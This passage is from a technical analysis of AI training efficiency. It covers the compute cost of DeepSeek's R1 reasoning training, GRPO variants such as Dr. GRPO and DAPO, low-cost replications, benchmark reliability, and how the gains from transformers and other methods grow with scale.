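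The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and that accuracy kept rising both with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. This probably helped competitors a good deal, because they now knew the approach worked and was worth scaling up.

OpenAI did not tell outsiders how it trained o1. The system card that OpenAI (2024) published in December describes the training data only in broad categories, such as public web pages and material licensed from partners. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a news report on the o1 preview, notes that the company had not disclosed the models' size, architecture or training details. OpenAI also hid o1's raw reasoning from users and showed them a summary instead, partly, it said, to protect its competitive advantage. Nobody outside the company can therefore say how much compute o1 took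 to develop, or when OpenAI first got the method to work.

### From DeepSeekMath to R1

DeepSeek had published GRPO in the DeepSeekMath paper seven months before o1. The paper's three lead authors were interns from Tsinghua and Peking universities, and Junxiao Song, a colleague at the company, had proposed the algorithm. The team applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained on 500 billion tokens of mostly mathematics and code. During training, the model made 64 attempts at each question, and its score on MATH rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. At this stage the rewards came from another trained network, not directly from an automatic check.

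The reinforcement learning took little compute. The team had about 144,000 questions and limited each attempt to 1,024 tokens, so one pass through the questions would produce at most 9.4 billion tokens. Generating, scoring and learning from those tokens would take up to 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or a little over a day on eight H100s at rated speed. The earlier training on 500 billion tokens had taken about 2.1 × 10²² FLOP by the 6ND rule.

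The improvement was also limited. Shao and colleagues found that training made the model's most common answer across many attempts more accurate, but did not raise the chance that at least one attempt was right. The model mostly became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO to the base model of DeepSeek-V3, without first fine-tuning it on examples of good reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the required format. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so the 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million attempts. Each attempt was limited to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and to 65,536 tokens after that.

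R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although DeepSeek did not directly reward any of this. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model, fine-tuned it on thousands of readable examples, then trained it with more reinforcement learning and about 800,000 further examples.

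| Test | R1-Zero | R1 | o1, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | 95.9% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces programming rating | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general instructions | 24.7% | 87.6% | – |

In mathematics, R1-Zero had already made nearly all of the gain. The later stages mattered more for programming and for general usefulness.

### What R1 cost

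DeepSeek gave the cost of this training in the revised version of its paper, published in *Nature* in 2025. The company used 512 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and 80 hours to train R1. The prices assume that each chip rents for $2 an hour. The last row is an estimate from the formula that Denain and Wu used for other Chinese companies, with a utilisation of 15% to 35%.

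| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total for reasoning training | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| Base model, estimated | 2.6 to 6.1 million | $5 million to $12 million |

The base model thus cost roughly 18 to 42 times as much as the reasoning training. At full rated speed, the chips could have done 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP in 147,000 chip-hours, about a sixth of what the base model took. They probably did much less, because chips run well below their rated speed when they generate text.

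The $294,000 also leaves out preliminary work and failed attempts. DeepSeek first tested the approach on A100 chips with a model of about 30 billion parameters. It also tried scoring individual reasoning steps and a search method modelled on AlphaGo, the Go program, but could not make either work well at scale. The paper gives no compute figures for this work.

A small lab could have invented GRPO but not trained R1. Eight H800s would need more than two years to supply 147,000 chip-hours, and they could not hold the model. Just running R1 takes 16, according to DeepSeek's instructions.

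### Why it worked in 2024

Reinforcement learning of this kind can only strengthen answers that the model already gives occasionally. If a model has probability p of solving a question, the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains at least one right answer is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

If a model has probability p of solving a problem, the chance that a group of 16 attempts includes at least one success is 1.6% when p is 0.1%, 15% when p is 1%, and 93% when p is 15.6%, which was R1-Zero's AIME score at the start of training. With a weak model, nearly every group consists of 16 failures, so a great deal of computation produces almost no learning.

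DeepSeek's early experiments fit this explanation. A 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model made no meaningful progress on the AIME, and their answers tended to become repetitive as they got longer. Models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters improved substantially. DeepSeek says its base model could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from because its pretraining included a lot of mathematics and code.

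A large model was not strictly necessary, however. DeepSeek also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for about 10,000 steps. It reached 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Specialised pretraining can evidently make up for some of the difference in size. The result also helps to answer the suspicion that R1 may have borrowed some of its reasoning from OpenAI's models, whose answers were among the web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3's base model. Qwen2-Math came out before o1, so it could not have copied o1's reasoning.

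Stronger base models only partly explain the timing. Mixture-of-experts and better memory management had also made the experiment affordable by 2024. In 2022 Minerva already solved a third of the MATH problems, often enough for GRPO to learn from them, but it used all 540 billion of its parameters for every token, nearly 15 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 uses. With a model like that, R1-Zero's training would have taken about 1.5 million H800-hours at the same utilisation. DeepSeek also generated its millions of long attempts with vLLM, the memory-saving program from Berkeley, which did not exist in 2022.

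The discovery, at least in its best-known form, therefore required large-scale pretraining. Groups that start from a released model don't have to do that pretraining themselves, and many have since tried to reproduce the results with very little compute, though researchers disagree about what those replications show.

### What reasoning training is worth in compute

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, estimated this improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. Ho and Berg fitted a curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their benchmark scores, and used it to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, it would have needed about nine times as much as it actually used. Across three benchmarks and several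 pairs of models, including two from Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

Ho and Berg compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and attributed the tenfold gain about equally to training and to longer thinking. Because the two gains multiply, each would be a little over threefold if the split were even. The comparison assumes that 3.7 Sonnet differs from 3.5 Sonnet only in its reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

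The estimate also leaves out the computing power needed to run the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20.

But extra tokens alone do not produce the same improvement, because a model has to learn to use a long chain of thought before the length helps. On mathematics competitions from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% of the problems with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Taking a majority vote among 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens than R1 but barely raised GPT-4o's score.

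The gain varies widely by task. Reasoning models did no better than their counterparts on about a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined, and the largest gains were in fields such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Ho and Berg think their estimate may be too low because they ignored other improvements in pretraining.

They estimate that the extra training compute was less than 20% for most of these early models. That share may have grown since. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* says that for GPT-5, released in 2025, OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

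## Low-cost replications of reasoning models

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, and within five days two university groups had released small versions of the experiment. Many others followed, some spending only a few hundred dollars on training. Nearly all of them started from models that Alibaba or DeepSeek had already pretrained, so their figures leave out most of the compute behind the result. Later experiments also raised doubts about how much of the models' ability came from this training and how much they already had.

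### Replications that ran reinforcement learning

*TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) taught a small model to play Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Most later projects used mathematics problems. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied nearly the same recipe to ten base models, with about 8,000 problems for each. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 129,000 problems and replaced GRPO with the older PPO. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University modified GRPO and called the result DAPO. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) kept the same settings throughout training. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) applied the approach to Cantonese, which has little training text.

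The table also includes Dr. GRPO and DeepScaleR, which have their own sections below. Scores are for AIME 2024.

| Project | Starting model | Chips and time | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero (Berkeley, January 2025) | Qwen2.5-3B | 2 GPUs, under $30 | Countdown only | Countdown only |
| DeepScaleR (Berkeley, February 2025) | R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 3,800 A100-hours, $4,500 | 28.8% | 43.1% |
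| Dr. GRPO (Sea AI Lab and Singapore universities, March 2025) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 216 A100-hours | 16.7% | 43.3% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo (Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, TikTok, March 2025) | Qwen2.5-32B | 2,304 H100-hours | 4.5% | 27.2% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (StepFun, Tsinghua, March 2025) | Qwen2.5-32B | 16 machines, hours not reported | 4.5% | 48.1% |
| DAPO (ByteDance, Tsinghua, March 2025) | Qwen2.5-32B | Hours not reported | 4.5% | 50% |
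| JustRL (Tsinghua, December 2025) | Same as DeepScaleR | About 11,500 A800-hours | 28% | 58% |
| CantoneseLLM v2 (September 2026) | Models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters | 1,697 GPU-hours | Aimed at Cantonese | Aimed at Cantonese |

Zeng and colleagues measured the 4.5% baseline for Qwen2.5-32B. The other two teams used different prompts, which might have given a slightly different starting score.

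The three projects that used Qwen2.5-32B show how much a small budget can limit the gain. The SimpleRL-Zoo run used 64 H100s for a day and a half, according to *simpleRL reason*, the project's code page. At $2.49 per GPU-hour, the April 2026 rental price that *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses to compare such projects, the run would cost about $5,700. The SimpleRL-Zoo model reached 27.2%, far below the other two projects' models.

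DeepSeek had run its own reinforcement learning on the same model and reached 47.0%. Hu and colleagues scored slightly higher in a tenth of the training steps, but their steps were much larger, with 64 attempts at each of 128 questions. Over 1,200 steps, that makes 9.8 million attempts. DeepSeek used 512 attempts per step to train R1-Zero. If it used the same number for its 32-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues generated nearly twice as many attempts. *Open Reasoner Zero*, the project's code page, describes training on 16 machines, which is more hardware than most small labs have.

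### Replications that copied a stronger model's reasoning

Other projects collected chains of thought from an existing reasoning model and trained an ordinary model to imitate them, using no reinforcement learning. The two best-known examples started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a version of the model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions.

| Project | Source of the reasoning | Examples | Training | Before | After |
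|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 (Berkeley, January 2025) | Alibaba's QwQ | 17,000 | 8 H100s for 19 hours, under $450 | 16.7% | 43.3% |
| s1 (Stanford and others, January 2025) | Google's Gemini | 1,000 | 16 H100s for 26 minutes | 26.7% | 56.7% |

At the same rental price, training s1 would cost about $17. Part of its gain came from a trick at test time. When the model was about to end its reasoning, the program added the word "Wait", which made it continue.

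Sky-T1 came out before R1 and copied a different model, but R1 soon became the most popular model to copy. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of the replications, reports that a version of s1 trained on R1's reasoning also scored 56.7%. Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% after DeepSeek trained it to imitate R1, compared with 47.0% after DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead. Imitation was thus cheaper and more effective for models of this size, but someone must first train the stronger model.

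### How Dr. GRPO corrected a bias in GRPO

Some replications improved the method. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found two biases in GRPO. One co-author was Penghui Qi of Sea AI Lab, who had also worked on zero-bubble scheduling. For a group of G attempts, GRPO maximises

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ)

where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in attempt i, and the inner sum runs over those tokens. The advantage Aᵢ is the attempt's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the standard deviation.

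The first bias comes from dividing by |oᵢ|. Suppose two wrong attempts both have an advantage of −0.58, but one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000. Each token of the short attempt gets a weight of −0.0058, and each token of the long one gets −0.00058. GRPO therefore penalises each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is long, and rewards each token of a right answer more when it is short. As a result, a model can learn to write long answers to problems it can't solve.

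The second bias comes from dividing the advantages by the standard deviation. If 8 of 16 attempts succeed, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages double. If only one succeeds, the standard deviation is 0.24, so they grow about fourfold. Very hard and very easy questions therefore get too much weight.

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", removes both divisions:

(1/G) Σᵢ Σₜ min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ), with Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean

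Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the rewards had nearly stopped rising. Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers with about the same accuracy. GRPO's length bias may explain part of the growth in R1-Zero's answers, which DeepSeek had presented as a sign of deeper reasoning. The team also found the length bias in five public PPO programs, including the one behind Open-Reasoner-Zero, although PPO's published formula does not contain it. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern with GRPO in a newer Qwen model.

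DAPO corrects the length bias differently, by dividing the sum over all attempts by their total number of tokens, so that every token in the group counts equally. It also raises the upper clipping limit. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, which makes it hard for the model to adopt unusual ideas. DAPO reports that Qwen2.5-32B scored 30% on the AIME after training with plain GRPO and 50% with all of DAPO's changes.

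Liu and colleagues trained their best model in 27 hours on eight A100s. Even at full rated speed, those chips could have done only 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP in that time, less than half of Barnett's figure for FlashAttention.

### How DeepScaleR saved compute with short answers

Luo, Tan and colleagues combined imitation with reinforcement learning. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and collected about 40,000 competition problems whose answers a program could check.

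They estimated that following DeepSeek's procedure directly, with attempts of up to 32,000 tokens for about 8,000 steps, would take at least 70,000 A100-hours even for such a small model, or about a year on eight chips. Most of this time goes into generating the attempts. In the main reinforcement-learning stage of CantoneseLLM v2, for example, text generation took up 81% of a typical step for the smaller model.

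DeepScaleR therefore began with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per attempt. An attempt cut off by the limit earned no reward, so the model first learned to reason concisely. The team raised the limit to 16,000 tokens after 1,040 steps and to 24,000 after 1,520. The whole run took 3,800 A100-hours, or 20 days on eight chips. The model scored 43.1% on the AIME, above the 40.0% scored by OpenAI's o1-preview, a far more general model.

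JustRL later trained the same starting model with a fixed length limit and reached 58%, using about three times as many chip-hours. JustRL also found that some popular additions, such as penalties for long answers, could make the result worse.

### Wrong rewards and unreliable scores

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues, at the University of Washington and elsewhere, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that did not favor correct answers. Random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding right ones. Llama and OLMo models did not benefit in the same way.

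Random rewards can strengthen a model's habits, even though they cannot teach it which answers are right. Qwen, for example, has a habit of writing code while reasoning, and its answers tend to be more accurate when it does. Shao's team found that the gain from random rewards disappeared without clipping, which restricts likely and unlikely tokens differently.

Memorization of test problems may also have contributed. Mingqi Wu and colleagues at Fudan University gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, but never did so on a newer test. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

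The baseline scores are unreliable too. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 69.0% of MATH-500 correctly when they gave it only the question, 50.6% with Alibaba's standard prompt format and 0.0% with DeepSeek's. A team that started with an unsuitable format could report a large gain even if training only restored what the model could already do.

AIME scores are also imprecise because the test has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 percentage points. A score of 43.3% from one attempt per question has a standard error of about 9 points. After training, one of Zeng and colleagues' models scored 40.0% in a single run but averaged 24.0% over 32 runs. Baselines can differ even for the same model. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is listed at 16.7% in the Sky-T1 comparison and 26.7% in the s1 comparison. Andreas Hochlehnert and colleagues, at Tübingen and Cambridge, found that changing only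 the random seed could shift results on such tests by several points, and that many reported gains from reinforcement learning shrank under careful testing.

These objections don't explain every gain. In SimpleRL-Zoo, Mistral-Small-24B, which has no connection to Qwen, improved from 43.6% to 70.6% on MATH-500. But its score on the MMLU knowledge test also rose, from 31.7% to 78.8%, after training on 8,000 mathematics problems. Those problems could not have taught it law or history, so it must have already stored most of the answers and learned to give them in a form that the test accepted.

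### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared trained models with their base models, varying the number of attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. This suggests that training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find, but narrows the range it tries. This result fits what DeepSeek had seen with its first GRPO model.

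However, counting a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts is right can overstate a base model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 23% of the problems this way. Yue's team checked some solutions by hand and found valid reasoning in many, so guessing does not fully explain the results.

Zeng and colleagues got the opposite result with Mistral-Small-24B. The trained model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base model, even with 128 attempts per problem. It also checked its work and abandoned failed approaches in about half its answers, which the base model had almost never done. But Liu and colleagues found such behaviour in DeepSeek-V3's base model before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did it more often, but its answers were not necessarily more accurate when it did.

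The length of training may explain some of the disagreement. Researchers at Nvidia took the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepScaleR started from and trained it for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original had failed in every attempt. The gains were smallest on tasks the original already did well, and on some mathematics tests the trained model solved fewer problems than the original when both were given many attempts. The run took about 16,000 H100-hours, so a small lab could repeat it in 12 weeks with eight chips.

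Researchers were still arguing about this in 2026. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* argues that RL training selects among things a model can already do. Testing such claims can take more compute than the training itself. For *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), 256 attempts at every problem from four years of the AIME took about 1,012 H800-hours, nearly five times as many chip-hours as Liu and colleagues' training run.

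The evidence so far suggests that short, cheap training runs mostly bring out abilities the model already has, while longer runs on varied tasks can add some new ones.

### The compute needed to predict larger runs

None of the small replications could show what would happen with a hundred times more training. Meta and several partners studied this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (October 2025), using more than 400,000 GPU-hours, 2.7 times the chip-hours DeepSeek used for all of R1's reasoning training. The same work would take nearly six years on eight chips.

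The team described each training method with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

Here R is the success rate after C hours of training, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. M is the number of hours it takes to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Short tests can lead researchers to pick the wrong method. Suppose two methods both start at 20% and have a B of 1. Method X has a ceiling of 60% and an M of 4,000 hours, and method Y has a ceiling of 50% and an M of 1,000 hours.

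| Training time | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 28% | 35% |
| 4,000 hours | 40% | 44% |
| 100,000 hours | 58% | 50% |

A lab that stopped at 4,000 hours would choose method Y. A careful lab could fit curves to the results of both methods and notice that Y was levelling off, but only if its runs were long enough to show it.

Meta's team found that many design choices, including how to average the loss over tokens, mainly changed how quickly a model approached its performance ceiling, while a few changed the ceiling itself. The team then combined the best choices and trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. Like DeepMind in its Chinchilla work, the team used many smaller runs to find a trend and one large run to confirm it. The large run alone would take 17 months on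 eight GPUs.

### How much disclosure reduced the cost

Anyone with enough chips can start from DeepSeek-V3's published base model and repeat only the reasoning training, which cost DeepSeek $294,000. The base model cost far more to train, so its release made the experiment roughly 20 to 40 times cheaper to repeat, not counting what DeepSeek spent on failed attempts.

The replications that cost a few hundred dollars produced weaker models. Liu and colleagues' run would cost about $260 at the price Luo and colleagues paid per A100-hour, but the resulting model scored 43.3% on the AIME, far below R1-Zero's 77.9%. Even the small models depended on a great deal of earlier compute. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-32B on 18 trillion tokens, which took 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3's base model took.

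The value of the published recipe is harder to isolate. The first SimpleRL experiments were published five days after R1, and Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) say they had done many of them independently before R1 came out. By then OpenAI had announced that reinforcement learning worked for reasoning, DeepSeek had published GRPO, and Alibaba had released a strong mathematics model. The R1 paper confirmed that simple rewards were enough and reported two failed approaches that others could then avoid.

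Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon achieved after one showed it was possible. But Epoch AI doubts that copying innovations can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, partly because companies that copy still spend heavily on experiments.

Even with public recipes to follow, two later projects had failures, and both reported how much compute these took. For CantoneseLLM v2, failed attempts added 46% to the cost of the reinforcement-learning stage. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes training a small model on puzzles to improve its mathematics. Repeating both versions of that training would take 1,192 chip-hours on Nvidia B200s, and pilot runs, abandoned settings and unreported tests added roughly two to three times that amount. The total would be at most about 4,800 chip-hours, or less than four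 weeks on eight chips.

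## Innovations whose benefit grows with scale

A method can help much more or much less in a large training run than in a small experiment. Researchers at MIT estimate that at the scale of training runs typical of 2017, an LSTM needed about 77 times as much compute as a transformer to reach the same loss. At the scale typical of 2023, they estimate that the transformer and DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law together improved efficiency more than a thousandfold. If they are right, most of the transformer's value appeared in training runs far larger than its inventors attempted.

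### Two straight lines on a log plot

Researchers often plot loss against training compute on logarithmic scales, where equal steps along an axis multiply the quantity by the same factor. Once they subtract the part of the loss that no model can remove, the best results for one design usually lie close to a straight line. The compute-equivalent gain of a new design is the horizontal distance between its line and the old design's line. If the lines are parallel, the gain is the same at every level of compute, and the innovation is called scale-invariant. If the new line is steeper, the gain grows with compute, and the innovation is called scale-dependent.

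Gundlach and colleagues fitted these two lines, where L is the loss and C the training compute:

transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2/C^0.093

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7/C^0.067

Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer. The results below are approximate because the published exponents are rounded.

| Transformer's training compute | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Gain |
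|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 37 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP | 220 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,300 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 8,000 |

The exponents differ by only 0.026, but every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. A test of both designs at 10¹⁵ FLOP would show a sixfold gain, which would be correct at that size but would greatly understate the gain in a large run.

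### What the MIT study measured

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain Ho and colleagues' estimate that better methods had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They began with ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and found small gains. AdamW gave a 1.67-fold gain over plain gradient descent, rotary position embedding a 1.44-fold gain over the original position method, and SwiGLU a 1.17-fold gain over an older activation function. Moving the normalisation step to the start of each layer gave a 1.87-fold gain. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

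The combined gain from these changes is smaller than the product of their separate gains. Going from an LSTM to a modern transformer improved efficiency 7.9-fold at this scale, while the product of the separate estimates is 21.7-fold. For four changes made to the transformer since 2017, the product was 3.55-fold and the measured gain 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. Removing one part from a design built around it does more damage than returning to the whole old design, so ablations overstate each part's contribution.

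Having explained less than a tenfold gain, the team turned to its scaling runs with small transformers and LSTMs. Only the switch from LSTMs to transformers changed the scaling exponent much. The 2017-style transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093, so later changes to the transformer hardly altered it. Replacing AdamW with plain gradient descent also made little difference.

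Extended to 2023 compute levels, the total gain is 3,360-fold. Because gains multiply, the team assigns credit in proportion to each gain's logarithm, so a hundredfold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one. By that measure, the transformer and the Chinchilla scaling law account for 88% of the total. The remaining 12% is a factor of about 2.65, consistent with a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts combined with the 1.33-fold gain from the smaller changes.

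These figures are revised from the study's first version, from November 2025, which gave 6,930-fold for 2023 and 21,400-fold for 2025 and attributed 91% of the 2025 figure to the two scale-dependent changes. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues submitted to the 2026 ICML conference still gives 6,930-fold, and most published commentary uses the older numbers. The revision roughly doubled the unexplained part of the 22,000-fold estimate, from about threefold to 6.5-fold.

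Ho and colleagues had attributed a much smaller share of the gains to the transformer than the roughly 70% in the MIT study. They treated it as a fixed sevenfold gain, which is about 20% of the total on the same logarithmic measure, or nearly two years of progress. They warned that this share could be too low if the design also made it easier to use more compute. In their summary of the work, they put the Chinchilla scaling law at another 8 to 16 months of progress.

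### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest LSTM in the study took about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, as estimated by the 6ND rule. The last two rows of the table depend on how LSTMs would perform with ten million to ten billion times as much compute. Epoch AI, discussing the first version of the study, described going from the experiments to 10²³ FLOP as "heroically extrapolating".

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much a wrong slope would matter. They changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain for 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain throughout this range, so that conclusion is much firmer than the figure of 3,360.

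Porian and colleagues got exponents of 0.092 to 0.106 in their scaling experiments, which gives the transformer's slope some outside support. There is much less support for the LSTM's slope, since hardly anyone has studied how LSTMs scale. The MIT team took most of the LSTM's settings, apart from the learning rate, from a 2017 paper and did not search for better ones at each size.

One of those settings was dropout, which the 2017 recipe used to switch off random parts of a network during training. Removing it lowered the loss of an LSTM with 3.3 million parameters from 6.5 to 5.9. According to the fitted line, an LSTM would otherwise need about eight times the compute to improve that much, which is as large as the modern transformer's whole advantage in the small ablations. If other settings suit small LSTMs better than large ones, the LSTM line is too shallow and the projected gap is too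 wide. Settings that did not suit every model size also contributed to OpenAI's error in 2020.

The team's estimate of a 3.7-fold gain from Chinchilla relies on DeepMind's original constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues had already corrected. With the corrected constants, the same calculation gives a little over twofold. This attributes less of the gain to Chinchilla and more to the transformer, but the total stays the same because the transformers in the experiments were already trained on plenty of text for their size.

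*On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* takes its twofold gain for mixture-of-experts from other papers, and that figure is probably too low. In a LessWrong discussion of the study, one commenter cites results from January 2025 in which models that used an eighth of their experts gained threefold and models that used a thirty-second gained sixfold. These models needed more training tokens per active parameter than dense ones, so comparisons that train both on the same amount of text understate the benefit. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, cites two more studies, one of which found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Although these estimates differ, the gain grows with compute in both studies.

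The experiments also leave out better data and post-training. Nobody has measured how the benefit of reinforcement learning grows with a model's size in a way that could be added to these totals. Forethought expects the benefit to grow strongly, because reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, but says the evidence is inconclusive.

### How the baseline changes the rate of progress

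The 77-fold gain for 2017 is much larger than the fivefold to sixfold gain in the translation tests that introduced the transformer, partly because the baselines differed. The MIT study compared the transformer with a plain LSTM of a kind available in 2012, while Vaswani and colleagues compared it with the best systems of 2017, including Google's LSTM with mixture-of-experts layers. By then, researchers had already achieved much of the improvement over a plain LSTM in other ways.

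When gains depend on scale, the choice of baseline can also determine whether there appears to be any progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers trained the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year with 4.2 times as much compute as the year before, without inventing anything, its efficiency relative to an LSTM would rise by about 63% a year. But it would remain twice as efficient as a dense transformer, because the researchers assume that mixture-of-experts helps equally at every scale. Both measurements would be correct, but only the comparison with a dense transformer would show that there had been no new inventions.

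In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that Ho and colleagues' estimate largely reflects this effect. Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, guesses that changes to architecture and training rules since 2018 have improved efficiency less than tenfold beyond the gains from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, or about 30% a year. He checks this against nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's program for training a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests for $73. OpenAI's original run cost about $43,000, so the cost fell 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, faster programs 2.5 and better data 8.

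Byrnes chose the four factors in that example to fit the total, which is the only measured figure. The comparison is still useful because it holds performance fixed at the level of a 2019 model, which removes most of the effect of growing scale. A hundredfold improvement remains even after allowing for cheaper hardware, so progress for small models was substantial, though the data may have contributed more than the design.

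A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that the MIT team had tested six innovations while the field had produced more than 40. The missing ones include multi-head latent attention, load balancing without a penalty, and Muon. A co-author of the study replied that it covers only the period up to mid-2023, to match Ho and colleagues' estimate. The list therefore doesn't undermine the explanation for that period, but it does limit what we can conclude from the study about later progress.

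Forethought used the first version's figures to separate the effect of new inventions from the effect of scale. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency rose 155-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 13 months. It rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months, when compute grew as it actually did. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers, so a lab that already had the transformer and stayed at that scale would have seen far slower progress.

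Anson Ho accepts much of this in an essay for Epoch AI, despite having led the study that the essay reinterprets. Ho points out that tenfold annual progress would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which is hard to believe of two such similar designs. Ho considers scale dependence and better data likely explanations but is not sure that either is enough. Better data explains more easily than scale dependence why models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute.

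Two slope changes in a decade are too few to say when another might come. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant concluded that progress would be slow without more hardware, because everything except those two changes had added so little. But another concluded that a third change could have effects nobody can predict.

### The Chicago classification and its tests

In May 2025, Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory classified seven methods as compute-dependent or compute-independent, relying mostly on published results. They then tested five of the methods on models based on GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. In the table, a gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient. Sparse attention reduces computation by letting each token attend to only some of the earlier tokens.

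| Method | Class | Gain from published results | Measured, 50 million | Measured, 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
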